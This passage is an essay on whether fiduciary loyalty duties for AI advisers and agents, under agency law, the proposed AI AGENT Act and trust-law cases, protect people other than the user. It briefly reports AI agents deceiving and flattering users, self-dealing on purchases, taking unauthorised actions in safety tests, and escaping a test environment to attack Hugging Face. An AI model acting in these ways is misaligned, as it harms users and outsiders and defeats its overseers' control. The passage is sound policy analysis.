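# Whether a fiduciary duty to one principal can restrain AI advice that harms outsiders

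## What a fiduciary duty is and whom it leaves out

A fiduciary is someone who holds power or influence on another person's behalf and must, by law, use it for that person's benefit. Trustees, lawyers, stockbrokers and company directors are all fiduciaries. For centuries, the law has held fiduciaries to a stricter standard than it applies to ordinary business dealings, because people who rely on an expert usually can't check the expert's work. AI systems now do some of the same work, such as giving financial and legal advice, and they increasingly place orders and book travel with little human involvement. Legal scholars have therefore proposed that these systems, or the companies behind them, should owe a fiduciary duty to the people they serve, and legislators have taken up the idea in a proposed AI AGENT Act.

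Most of this work concerns harm to the user, for instance from a shopping assistant that favours whichever seller pays its maker. But a decision can benefit the person who makes it while harming others, and an adviser who owes loyalty only to that person may have no reason to object.

The *principal* is the person, company or government that an adviser works for. The *adviser* can be a human or an AI system, and becomes an *agent* when it also acts. An *outsider* is anyone affected by the principal's decision to whom the adviser owes no duty of loyalty, such as a supplier, a rival firm, a foreign state or the public.

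### Loyalty, care, candour and obedience

The usual American starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 1.01, agency begins when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act for her and under her control, and the agent accepts. Under section 8.01, the agent has a general fiduciary duty "to act loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship. Courts use this rule. For example, California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 4102. Duty of Undivided Loyalty*, lists section 8.01 among its authorities.

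*Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007), by the Restatement's lead drafter, separates an agent's duty of loyalty from duties of performance, which include care, candour and obedience. Its first example of disloyalty is a house sale in Lincoln, Nebraska, in 1926. The buyer unknowingly offered $500 more than the lowest price the owner had told the estate agent she would accept. The agent took the offer and kept the $500. If he worked for the seller, as is usual, he was disloyal even though she received the minimum she had set, because she had an interest in the whole proceeds of the sale.

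The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. A bookkeeper who files a client's tax return a month late breaches it, even though she gained nothing by the delay. The duty of candour requires a reasonable effort to tell the principal whatever matters to the job. A buyer's agent who learns that the cellar floods must tell the buyer, even if the sale then falls through and the agent loses the commission.

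Obedience means staying within the authority the principal gave and following the principal's lawful instructions. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent told to send a document by overnight mail for at most $100. The agent may choose the courier, since the principal left that open, but an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. Because the duty covers only lawful instructions, a clerk whose employer tells her to forge a receipt has no duty to do it.

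Outsiders appear in the Restatement's more specific loyalty rules (sections 8.02 to 8.05), but only as people whom the agent must not favour. An agent may not take a benefit from a third party in connection with the work, deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, assist the principal's competitors, or use the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes. The principal can consent to any of this under section 8.06 after full disclosure, but an outsider has no matching power to insist on better treatment. DeMott explains that a disloyal agent is liable to the principal for the principal's loss.

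The law instead protects outsiders by making employers liable, under section 2.04, for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If a careless delivery driver injures a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* builds a general account of the field on this idea: people may act through agents, but they may not escape the consequences by doing so. The employer's liability doesn't give the driver a duty of loyalty to the cyclist.

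### Who would owe the duty

Nobody can sue an AI system. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the orthodox reason, which is that a principal or an agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe obligations. A computer program is neither a human being nor a legal body such as a corporation, so agency law treats it as the user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way its designer never expected, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool.

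The comparison with a fax machine no longer describes the technology well. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites research in which AI systems strategically withheld information, deceived people and flattered them, and argues that duties of honesty are highly relevant to such systems. But a court may not be able to enforce those duties against the software. Kolt (2025), in the preprint of *Governing AI Agents*, notes that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Designing them to care about money might make them easier to punish, but it would also give them interests that could conflict with the user's, and the duty of loyalty exists to control such conflicts.

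An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, dissents, arguing that sufficiently sophisticated programs should have the status of legal agents because this would give users and third parties the protection of a developed body of law. It might, but a judgment against a program can be collected only if the program has assets or somebody insures it, and then a person or company is paying anyway.

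Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, puts the duty on the deployer, the company that offers the system to users. Whether the deployer owes it would depend on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. A company that sells an "AI financial adviser" has invited trust that the maker of a general chatbot may not have, even if some users trust the chatbot's answers without question. Where the duty applies, the deployer could not profit at the user's expense through self-dealing or kickbacks, and could not avoid the duty with a disclaimer buried in its terms of service. Marks thinks courts could begin applying this duty without new legislation.

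Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would rather build loyalty into the software. They treat agency law as a specification for engineers that lists harms to avoid and goals to meet, and they want loyalty added to alignment training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour to fit human values. Their earlier article gives an example of what current training can miss. A user asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has done what the user literally asked, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

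A duty on the deployer works mainly through lawsuits and the fear of them, while a duty built into the system's design shapes every answer the system gives. Both duties are owed to the user.

### Two cases

In the first case, the testing case, the head of an AI company asks an AI adviser whether to cut three months of safety testing to release a new model before a rival does. Advice to cut the testing would be *race advice*, meaning advice to move faster or take more risk to get ahead of a rival. The outsiders include the people who will use the model, the wider public if the model turns out to be dangerous, and the rival.

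The principal here is the company, not the person asking. DeMott counts officers among a company's agents, so the head of the company owes it loyalty too. A bonus for an early launch would give her a reason to want the tests cut, but an adviser loyal to the company should give her bonus no weight.

In the second case, the delegation case, a company asks an AI adviser whether to hand its purchasing and hiring to AI agents. The agents would choose suppliers, place orders, screen applicants and make job offers. A recommendation to do this would be *delegation advice*, meaning advice to hand more decisions to AI systems. The outsiders are suppliers, job applicants and the employees who do this work now.

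In both cases the adviser only gives advice. Kolt describes language models as "copilots", which produce content on request, and AI agents as "autopilots", which take actions to reach a goal. Riedl and Desai argue that text can do damage, but less of it because a human has to interpret the text and act on it. In the testing case that human is the head of the company, who can read the advice, doubt it, and ask her engineers. In the delegation case a human also makes the initial choice, but she is choosing whether to set up systems that will then make many decisions without anyone reviewing each one. A mistake in the advice would be repeated in every purchase and every rejected application until somebody noticed.

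Whether section 8.01 fits an AI system also depends on whether the system advises or acts. DeMott explains that a common-law agent represents the principal and can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract. An architect or a garage mechanic provides a service and usually isn't an agent in this sense. An AI system that only answers questions looks more like the architect, while one that places binding orders looks more like an agent. This doesn't defeat the proposals, since trustees and directors are fiduciaries without being common-law agents, and Marks's proposed test depends on the trust a system cultivates. But section 8.01 is only a model for a duty on AI advice and doesn't already govern that advice.

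### Two kinds of conflict

According to DeMott, most disloyal acts arise because the agent either has a personal interest at stake or serves two principals who want different things. The estate agent with the $500 had a personal interest. Her example of divided service is an English case, *Hilton v. Barker Booth & Eastwood*, in which one law firm acted for both the seller and the buyer of a site. The firm didn't tell the seller that it had lent the buyer the deposit, or that the buyer had recently come out of prison after a fraud conviction. It couldn't have disclosed either fact without betraying the buyer.

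The rule also applies when the principal doesn't obviously lose. DeMott takes from the Restatement the example of a jockey who is due a $500 fee from a racehorse's owner and secretly accepts a gambler's promise of $5,000 if the horse wins. The owner also wants to win, but may want the horse kept fresh for later races. The jockey is disloyal even if the horse wins, because the promise gives him a reason to interpret the owner's instructions in the way that suits the gambler.

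All of these are conflicts between an adviser and a principal in which the principal may be harmed. The duty of loyalty was designed for such conflicts, and they can easily arise in the delegation case. Suppose the company that makes the adviser also sells purchasing agents, so it profits if the adviser recommends delegation. Under a duty of loyalty, the adviser should disclose that interest and recommend the product only if it is good for the client.

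Now suppose the adviser and its maker have nothing to gain. The AI agents would save the company money, partly by squeezing small suppliers and partly by rejecting some good applicants whom a human recruiter would have interviewed. The suppliers and applicants lose, but nobody has betrayed the company. This is a conflict between a principal and outsiders, and the only rule in section 8.01 that applies is that the agent must serve the principal. Kolt gives similar examples, in which an AI agent that runs an online business might discriminate unfairly on price or buy products that do serious environmental damage, even though nobody has misused it.

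Kolt's article recommends an overarching duty of loyalty because users can't foresee every way in which a system might work against them. Later it argues that designers should not aim for "single-minded loyalty", because an agent that serves one user well can harm everybody else. These positions are compatible if the duty of loyalty is meant to protect users from the competing interests of the system's maker, and outsiders need some other protection. Kolt leaves open whose interests an AI agent should ultimately serve.

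Kolt mentions a possible reply, borrowed from a debate about social media platforms, that a system with an enormous number of users would be serving the public if it served all of them. I doubt that matters much for the two cases, because an adviser working for one company isn't adding up the interests of every user, and many of the people its advice affects may not be users at all.

That possibility helps little in the two cases, though, because Marks ties the duty to a specific deployment, not to a company's users in general.

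In both cases, the question is whether a duty of loyalty changes the adviser's answer, and in which direction, compared with the same adviser under no such duty. If the maker profits from delegation, loyalty should make advice about delegation more cautious. If the adviser would otherwise have held back out of concern for the public, loyalty to the company could make its advice about the race bolder. If the adviser has no stake in the launch and never gave the public any weight, the duty may not change its answer about the three months of testing.

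## What proposals for loyal AI agents say about people other than the user

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, is Congress's most direct attempt so far to regulate AI agents. It first appeared as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026. Much of it concerns competition, and would require a large online platform to let a customer use an AI agent of her choice to shop, post or change account settings. The rest concerns whom that agent serves. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer who uses Amazon's assistant, Alexa. Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa acted in her interests and not in Amazon's.

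### The agent's duties to its user

The draft calls such a program a *custodial user agent*, meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf. Under the duties in section 3(g), the agent may not manage the user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against her directions or reasonable expectations.

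The rule about benefiting the agent targets self-dealing, such as booking a more expensive hotel to earn a commission. Read literally, it doesn't cover that example, because the draft defines the agent as software and treats the company that runs it as a separate "provider", and the commission goes to the company. The other rules would usually cover it, because a user who pays $30 too much for a room has suffered a foreseeable harm, and she reasonably expected the agent to look for the better price. The draft doesn't rule out all commissions. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a guide to the draft, accepts that providers might earn money from affiliate links, so long as the agent hasn't put its own interests above the consumer's.

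The rule about harm requires the agent to avoid foreseeable harm "to the user". Those words exclude foreseeable harm to a seller, a neighbour or a stranger, unless it in turn harms the user.

The rule about directions can harm outsiders. Suppose a woman wears a new coat to two parties, then tells her agent to claim a refund by falsely saying the coat arrived torn. The agent is doing what she asked and gains nothing itself, while she gets back the price of the coat. If the shop rarely checks such claims, she is unlikely to suffer for it. Other law forbids the lie, but section 3(g) doesn't include a duty to obey other law.

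The shop's lawyer could instead cite the part of the section that requires the care, skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person", and argue that such a person wouldn't invent a torn coat. The section doesn't specify whom that care must protect. But agency law treats care as something an agent owes to its principal, and a court would probably read this duty the same way. The record-keeping duty also favours the user. The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to her if she asks, but it needn't keep any that she has told it to delete, so the records of what she told her agent may be gone when the shop wants to see them.

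Users can't waive any of these duties by contract, terms of service or any other form of consent. This is stricter than the Restatement, which lets a principal agree to otherwise disloyal conduct after full disclosure. It could also make it harder for a provider to protect outsiders through its terms of service, because under the draft, terms that conflict with the duties don't count in determining what a user could reasonably expect. A provider could probably still build an agent that declines to file false claims, since section 3(g) restricts how an agent may act but doesn't require it to act. A term that has the agent buy from more expensive suppliers with better labour records would be more doubtful, unless the user had asked for that.

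Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and the duties seem to have changed little, if at all, from the draft. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists the same length, 25 pages, and the same federal statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the introduced bill's duties in nearly the same terms, including the ban on waivers. Warner is the only sponsor listed in the Senate's record. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and was still pending there when the firm wrote.

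### What the bill offers everyone else

Senator Mark Warner's office published *AI AGENT Act*, a short summary of the draft, in June and *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a booklet with the introduced bill, in July. Both promise to protect businesses and online providers, as well as users, from "AI agent abuse or misuse". The draft itself gives most of that protection to the platforms.

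Under section 3(f), a platform may cut off an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". It may also set security standards and deny access to agents that fail them, though it must report each denial to the Federal Trade Commission, which hears appeals. The platform may charge for excessive traffic, and the guide to the draft gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour.

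The shop that sold the coat is in a weaker position. If it sells through a large marketplace, the marketplace decides whether to cut the agent off, and one false refund claim would not meet the "repeatedly" requirement. The FTC could remove the agent's provider from its register, but only for breaching the duties in section 3(g), which protect users. In setting a fine, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, but not each affected seller. Users, large platforms and agents could file complaints. The shop could do so only if it counted as a user of the marketplace, and it would then have to show that the agent had violated the Act.

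Section 4(g) comes closest to addressing harm to outsiders in general. It would have the FTC set up a working group with the Treasury, the Justice Department and other agencies within 180 days. The group would develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' actions that result from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". This doesn't cover harm to private individuals, or harm that an agent does when it works exactly as its user intended. In the delegation case, purchasing agents might squeeze small suppliers through hard but lawful bargaining. That involves no fraud or mistake, and the company would be unlikely to call it misuse.

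The bill also has no rule for dividing the loss when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine give the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than she expected. The loss could fall on her, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider.

### Advice the bill doesn't reach

These duties apply only to software that deals with a large online platform on a user's behalf. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The bill wouldn't cover an adviser that helps the head of an AI company decide whether to cut three months of testing, or one that advises a government about a rival state, because neither deals with such a platform for a user.

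The draft might partly cover the delegation case. A purchasing agent that orders through a giant marketplace resembles a custodial user agent, but the draft calls the right to appoint one an "individual's right", and it isn't clear that a company could use it. Even if a company could, section 3(g) would govern the orders and not the earlier advice to let AI agents place them.

A chatbot could count as a large platform, because the draft bill includes AI services among online providers. But a platform's main obligation is to give other companies' agents access. The bill wouldn't require a chatbot with 60 million subscribers to give those subscribers loyal advice unless it also acted as their agent on a platform.

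Goodman identifies a drawback of delegation that would remain even if every agent were faithful. Shoppers have to weigh price against quality and ethics, and people who hand that work to an agent may lose the habit. She presents this as a loss to the shopper, but it could also affect outsiders. A man comparing two shirts may decide to pay more for the one made by a better employer. An agent trained on his past purchases may never offer him that choice, particularly if he has usually bought the cheaper shirt.

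The Secure AI Development Act, another bill in Senator Mark Warner's package, bears more directly on the testing case. As Warner describes it in the same booklet, it would require the most advanced models to undergo testing led by the National Security Agency before release. If Congress passed it, a competent adviser in the testing case would have to tell the company that some of its testing was compulsory. That restraint would come from a rule binding the company, and it would apply whether or not the adviser was loyal. On the day Warner introduced the package, OpenAI reported that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, about 700 of them took part in the attack, and Warner cited it when he presented his bills. A duty of loyalty to consumers would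 not have protected Hugging Face, because it was an outsider.

### The scholars' proposals

In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy agents, beginning in sectors such as health care and finance. The duty would apply only while an agent acts for a user with authority she has delegated to it. They think Congress or a regulator would have to create this duty. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and users don't control AI agents that way, so they doubt that judges would impose the duty on their own. Marks is more hopeful about the courts, but Marks's version of the duty rests on trust and doesn't require an agency relationship.

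Under the proposal, companies would have four obligations. They would have to disclose commercial deals that could influence the agent. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

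All four proposals protect the user. Third parties appear mainly as a source of conflicts of interest, such as the affiliated hotel that pays for a booking. The approval rule might occasionally help an outsider, because a person who has to confirm an action may notice that it will hurt somebody and stop. But she also stands to gain from the action. In the delegation case, a manager who must approve a list of rejected job applicants may look for good employees the company would miss, and approve the other rejections.

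The brief's other recommendations offer outsiders more. An agent now usually presents its user's login details, so a bank or shop sees only the user and can't tell whether a request exceeds what she authorised. Afterwards, there may be no record connecting a harmful act to the company responsible. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry verifiable credentials that identify the user, the deploying company and the limits of the agent's authority. They also want companies to report incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage. A supplier who lost money could then find out whose agent caused the loss, but recovering the money would depend on other law.

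Riedl and Desai want an AI agent to serve its user's interests, with the explicit limit that it must not break the law in doing so. O'Keefe and co-authors build their proposal for Law-Following AI around a similar limit. This limit covers the false refund claim. It restrains the agent less in the delegation case, where a company can lawfully press its suppliers for lower prices and turn down good applicants. In the testing case, its effect depends on whether any law requires the three months of testing.

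Loyalty of this kind can still protect outsiders when the harm comes from an agent ignoring its principal's wishes. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In 19 of 122 test cases, agents took unauthorised actions outside the limits of the test, including attempts to deceive real people. Agents that kept to their instructions would have left those people alone. The same holds for the attack on Hugging Face. But this protection depends on what the principal wants. In the testing case the company may want the early launch, and in the delegation case it wants the savings, so an adviser that follows the company's wishes more closely is no safer for outsiders.

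### Whether loyalty to users also serves society

Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, a working draft for a conference on robotics and law, argues that fiduciary principles, especially loyalty, would make AI systems act in the interests of both their users and society at large. In one example, she supposes that Meta trained its algorithms to maximise clicks, that this led them to promote inflammatory content, and that Meta's engineers probably noticed. In her account, the company then had to choose between its own profit and the health of democracy, and fiduciary law becomes relevant at that point.

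The example supports her if the content also harms users. A user who spends evenings arguing with strangers and regrets it the next day would be better off with a calmer feed, which a loyal platform would provide, and the country might be better off too. But another user may enjoy angry posts about an ethnic minority and suffer no harm from them. Loyalty to that user gives the platform no reason to stop showing them, and the people the posts attack may not use the platform at all.

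Boine addresses this by adding a second duty. The primary beneficiary would be the person on whom a company uses its AI system. Society would be a secondary beneficiary, owed a duty closer to care than to loyalty. An AI assistant would carry out a user's request "unless it poses a risk to society". That could restrain advice in both cases, but the restraint would come from the duty to society, which would have to override the duty of loyalty to the user.

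Boine writes that courts enforce the second duty, the duty of care, less than the duty of loyalty, and that they usually find a breach only after someone has been injured. She concludes that court-made duties of care are not the best way to make AI systems safe. In the testing case, a claim that the public can bring after a dangerous model has hurt people comes too late to restore the three months of testing, though the prospect of such claims might deter the company.

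Boine's exception also needs a threshold. Every new AI model poses some risk to society, as does every new car, so the adviser could never help with a launch if any risk triggered the exception. If only serious risks count, someone has to decide how serious they must be, and the adviser's client would want to make that decision. Boine proposes regulatory oversight as well as lawsuits, and a regulator could set the threshold in advance.

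Her choice of primary beneficiary creates another difficulty. She includes people who don't know that a company is using an AI system on them, which brings in many who would otherwise be outsiders. Suppose the company in the delegation case uses a chatbot to interview job applicants. The company would owe each applicant loyalty because it is using the system on them. But if fifty people apply for one job, the chatbot can't serve the best interests of all fifty, and the company wants it to serve the company's own interests. The chatbot could treat every applicant fairly, but a rule against discrimination would suit that aim better than a duty of loyalty.

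Legal scholars debated similar problems before AI agents existed. Jack Balkin proposed that companies that collect people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty to their users, and he has also proposed separate duties to the public. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. As Boine summarises them, they argued that a company such as Facebook already owes duties to its shareholders, who profit from the addictive and sensational features that a company loyal to its users would remove. They also worried that the company's loyalties would be divided among still more groups, including advertisers, content producers and people who don't use the site.

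A reasonable answer to the objection about shareholders is that the law can rank users above them within a defined area. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that in health care and finance, duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Boine suggests that paid subscriptions would also help, since a company that depends on its customers' fees has more reason to please them.

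Neither ranking users first nor charging them subscriptions protects people who don't use the service. Ranking users first addresses the threat from shareholders, but it causes harm when a user benefits at a stranger's expense. Subscriptions could make this worse, because a company that pays monthly for an AI adviser can switch to one that raises fewer objections to an early launch.

Boine credits Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, along with Andrew Tuch, with answering the critics. She quotes the part of Hartzog and Richards's argument that distinguishes loyalty from care. They argue that care is about injury, while loyalty is about whether a company has a person's best interests in mind and refrains from exploiting conflicts of interest. Their example is the American retailer Target, which learned to predict which customers were pregnant. Customers disliked receiving coupons that revealed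 this, so Target hid the baby coupons among irrelevant ones for wine glasses and lawn mower blades. Hartzog and Richards describe the practice as legal and see no breach of a duty of care, but they call it a clear breach of loyalty.

This shows that a duty of loyalty can reach conduct that injures nobody in the usual legal sense, which is an advantage over a duty of care. The people it protects are still Target's customers. Boine mentions elsewhere that companies can infer personal information about some people from data about others. Suppose a retailer openly asks a pregnant customer whether it may study her purchases in return for a discount, and she gladly agrees. The retailer has been loyal to her. It can then use data from her and thousands of others like her to guess which other women are pregnant. If those women are also its customers, the retailer owes them loyalty too and may not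 exploit the guess. But if it sells the prediction tool to an employer, the employer may screen women who have never dealt with the retailer, and the retailer's duty of loyalty to its customers does not cover them.

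## Whether a loyal adviser may weigh harm to others for its own sake

If the retailer's customers cared about the women whom the employer screens, those women might still benefit from the retailer's loyalty to its customers. A duty to serve a person's interests can protect anyone whose welfare is among those interests, so its effect on outsiders depends on what "interests" covers.

### Three meanings of the principal's interest

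A principal's interest could mean what she has instructed, what is good for her, or what she would want if she knew the facts and thought them over. These usually coincide, but they can differ. A woman might tell her broker to buy a fund with high fees when a cheaper one would leave her richer. She doesn't know that both funds hold tobacco shares, which she would refuse to own because her brother died of lung cancer. A broker who follows her instructions buys the fund she named. One who looks after her finances buys the cheaper fund, and one who serves her considered wishes looks for a fund without tobacco, even if it earns a little less.

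For the AI company in the testing case, instructions come from the board and the policies it has adopted. The company's good is usually its long-term value. Its considered wishes are harder to identify because a company has no conscience. The best evidence of them is its charter, its stated purpose and what its directors would decide after hearing the facts.

The argument that loyalty forbids an adviser to weigh harm to outsiders runs as follows:

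1. A loyal adviser may act only for the principal's interest.
2. Harm to outsiders is no part of that interest, except where it costs the principal something.
3. An adviser has no reason to mention a harm that it may not weigh.

If all three premises are true, an adviser in the testing case should leave harm to the public out of its advice unless an accident would cost the company money, for example through lost sales or lawsuits.

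### Acting only for the principal

Trust law gives the first premise its strongest support. *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff 2020) examines whether trustees may consider companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records when they invest. The article draws on consulting work for Federated Hermes, an asset manager that attached the article to a letter to American securities regulators (Federated Hermes 2020).

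American trust law starts from the *sole-interest rule*, under which a trustee must act only for the beneficiary's benefit. Acting from any other motive is a breach, even if the beneficiary loses nothing. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff illustrate the rule with the executors of the painter Mark Rothko, who sold or consigned nearly 800 of his paintings to a single gallery. One executor was an officer of the gallery and another was an artist who wanted its favour, and the court held that both were disloyal. According to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, the result would have been the same if their mixed motives had been admirable. A trustee who gains nothing and only wants to help a worthy project is also disloyal.

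The *best-interest rule*, typical of corporate law, allows a mixed motive, but the fiduciary must then show that the decision was fair and in the principal's best interests. It suits relationships in which people often choose an adviser for expertise that overlaps with his own interests. The strict rule suits relationships in which conflicts of interest seldom help the beneficiary and she can't easily monitor the trustee.

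An AI adviser could fall on either side of that line. Its client can't easily tell why it recommended one course over another, which favours the strict rule. But a company might choose an adviser because of its reputation for caution about public safety, much as it might hire a director for their industry experience.

Even the strict sole-interest rule doesn't require a trustee to ignore social harm. Suppose two trustees sell their shares in the same oil company, one because the shares seem overpriced given legal and regulatory risks the market has underestimated, and the other to reduce pollution. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff call the first approach "risk-return" ESG and the second "collateral benefits" ESG. Only the first trustee is loyal under the sole-interest rule, although both made the same sale. The rule permits ESG investing only if the trustee reasonably concludes that it will improve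 the beneficiary's returns for the risk taken, and if that is the trustee's only motive.

One objection is that a trustee who cares about pollution can hide that motive by talking about share prices. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reply that the duty of prudence requires her to document her analysis and revisit it periodically. To keep up the pretence, she must act on that analysis, even if it favours buying the oil company's shares.

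This makes the pretence harder, but it also means the financial argument protects outsiders only some of the time. An adviser that counts a dangerous AI model only as a threat to sales must recommend cutting the tests whenever it expects the early launch to bring in more than the danger would cost the company, even though the harm to the public could be just as large.

In bulletins of 2015 and 2018, the US Department of Labor said that a pension trustee could use social benefits to choose between two investments that were equally good for the beneficiary. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff disagree. They argue that if two investments offer the same return for the same risk, the trustee should normally buy both, because spreading the money reduces risk. Even if she can buy only one, they wouldn't let her consider social benefits, because estimates of risk and return are so contestable that a trustee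 could use a supposed tie to hide a mixed motive.

A company can't both run the tests and skip them, so the advice to buy both has no equivalent in the testing case. False ties are a more serious worry there because forecasts of what a three-month lead is worth are very rough, and an adviser that wanted to protect the public could often adjust its forecast until the options came out equal.

The dispute over pension trustees has since become political. The Labor Department made formal rules on it under both the Trump and Biden administrations. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organisation, published an article favouring a return to the strict standard, on the grounds that mixed motives lead to poor judgment and financial loss. Several states have also passed laws. *The Legal Limits of ESG in Fiduciary Decision-Making* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that these typically require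 investment decisions to rest solely on financial factors. A trustee may therefore look imprudent for ignoring climate risk in one state, but in another she risks breaching her duty by considering it if she appears to put social aims ahead of returns.

The sole-interest rule is usually only a default. The person who sets up a private trust can authorise the trustee to consider social benefits, and the best-interest rule then applies. Under the traditional rule, even a trustee with this permission would probably be in breach if she materially sacrificed the beneficiary's returns. Delaware went further in 2018, when it allowed the enforcement of trust terms that prescribe a socially responsible strategy "with or without regard to investment performance".

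Beneficiaries can consent too, but only for themselves. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff describe a trust that pays a mother for life and then passes to her young daughter. The mother can accept lower returns for the sake of the environment, but she can't consent for her daughter, who would inherit less.

Private pensions are the main exception. The federal law governing them, ERISA, makes the sole-interest rule mandatory, and the Supreme Court has held that the "benefits" a trustee must pursue are financial ones. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff explain this as a paternalistic policy that protects retired workers from poor decisions they made when they were younger.

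An AI company hardly needs that kind of protection from its own moral concerns. If its board tells an adviser to recommend against any launch that would seriously endanger the public, even a profitable one, the adviser is loyal in doing so. Even if a loyal adviser may act only for the principal's interest, it can therefore act out of concern for outsiders, but only if the principal authorizes it.

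### Whether the principal's interest includes other people

Without an explicit instruction, an adviser has to decide what the principal's interest includes. The answer differed across three cases, one about a pension fund, one about two charities and one about a company.

In the first, *Cowan v Scargill*, the British coal miners' union wanted the miners' pension fund to help save their industry. According to the blog post *Passing bull 304* (2022), the union wanted the fund's investment policy to reflect the overwhelming wish of the union and the fund's members. The union's trustees wanted to stop new overseas investment, gradually sell the fund's existing holdings abroad and withdraw from industries that competed with coal. The trustees nominated by the National Coal Board went to court.

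ICLR's official law report of *Cowan and Others v. Scargill and Others* (1984) gives the question as whether the union's policy was in the beneficiaries' interests. Sir Robert Megarry held that it wasn't, and that the union's trustees would be in breach of trust if they followed the union's instructions. *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* says the decision is usually read to mean that financial return should be trustees' sole concern and that they should disregard the ethics of the companies they invest in. The article also reports heavy criticism. Some critics find no authority for the decision, and the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has suggested that it could be disregarded.

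If the members wanted to save the pits, Megarry put their financial interests ahead of their wishes. But a miners' pension fund can't easily follow its beneficiaries' wishes, because they may want different things. The fund also supports people who have left the industry, and a retired miner's widow may care more about her pension than about new mining jobs. The case offers less guidance for an adviser with one client whose moral views are clear.

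Megarry was also more forgiving about motive than American trust law. A case summary, *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, quotes his view that trustees who decide rightly on erroneous grounds would probably not be liable, "for the decision itself was right". If courts judged AI advisers this way, an adviser could recommend the three months of testing purely out of concern for the public, without liability, as long as the tests were also good for the company. Under the sole-interest rule, the same advice would be disloyal.

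*The shortform best interests duty* (2018), an article on English trust law, argues that a literal duty to act in someone's "best interests" is dangerous, imprecise and unworkable. Measuring interests in money makes the duty more precise but leaves out anything the beneficiary values more than money.

The High Court gave non-financial aims much more weight in *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission*. The case concerned two charities, the Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust. Their main purposes were protecting the environment and relieving poverty, according to Law & Religion UK's *Trustee investment policy*. The trustees wanted to exclude many investments that didn't fit the goals of the Paris Agreement on climate change, and asked the court to confirm that they could do this even if it might reduce their returns.

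Mr Justice Michael Green approved the policy on April 29, 2022, according to *Landmark judgment on investment powers of charity trustees* (2022), a report by XXIV Old Buildings, the barristers' chambers involved. Somers-Joce and Koch explain in *Butler-Sloss v The Charity Commission* (2022) that trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purposes. Where an investment may conflict with those purposes, trustees must balance the extent of the conflict against the risk of financial loss. If they do this properly, a court won't fault them merely because it would have struck a different balance. A case note, *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, concludes that trustees have a broader discretion to consider ethics than lawyers had understood.

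The trustees in this case could protect the climate because environmental protection was one of their charities' purposes, so the judgment doesn't give every trustee the same permission. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reach a similar conclusion about American law. The Sierra Club, an environmental charity, could sell its shares in fossil fuel companies as a substitute for spending money directly on its cause. A university would need another justification, such as a reasonable belief that the sale wouldn't materially harm its portfolio.

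A business normally has no charitable purpose, but *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* tested whether its directors must still consider interests outside the business. James McRitchie sued the directors of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. His complaint alleged that Meta's internal research had found that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls, and that Meta put user engagement ahead of users' safety. The board had cited $5 billion in safety spending when it opposed shareholder proposals about such harms. McRitchie answered that Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

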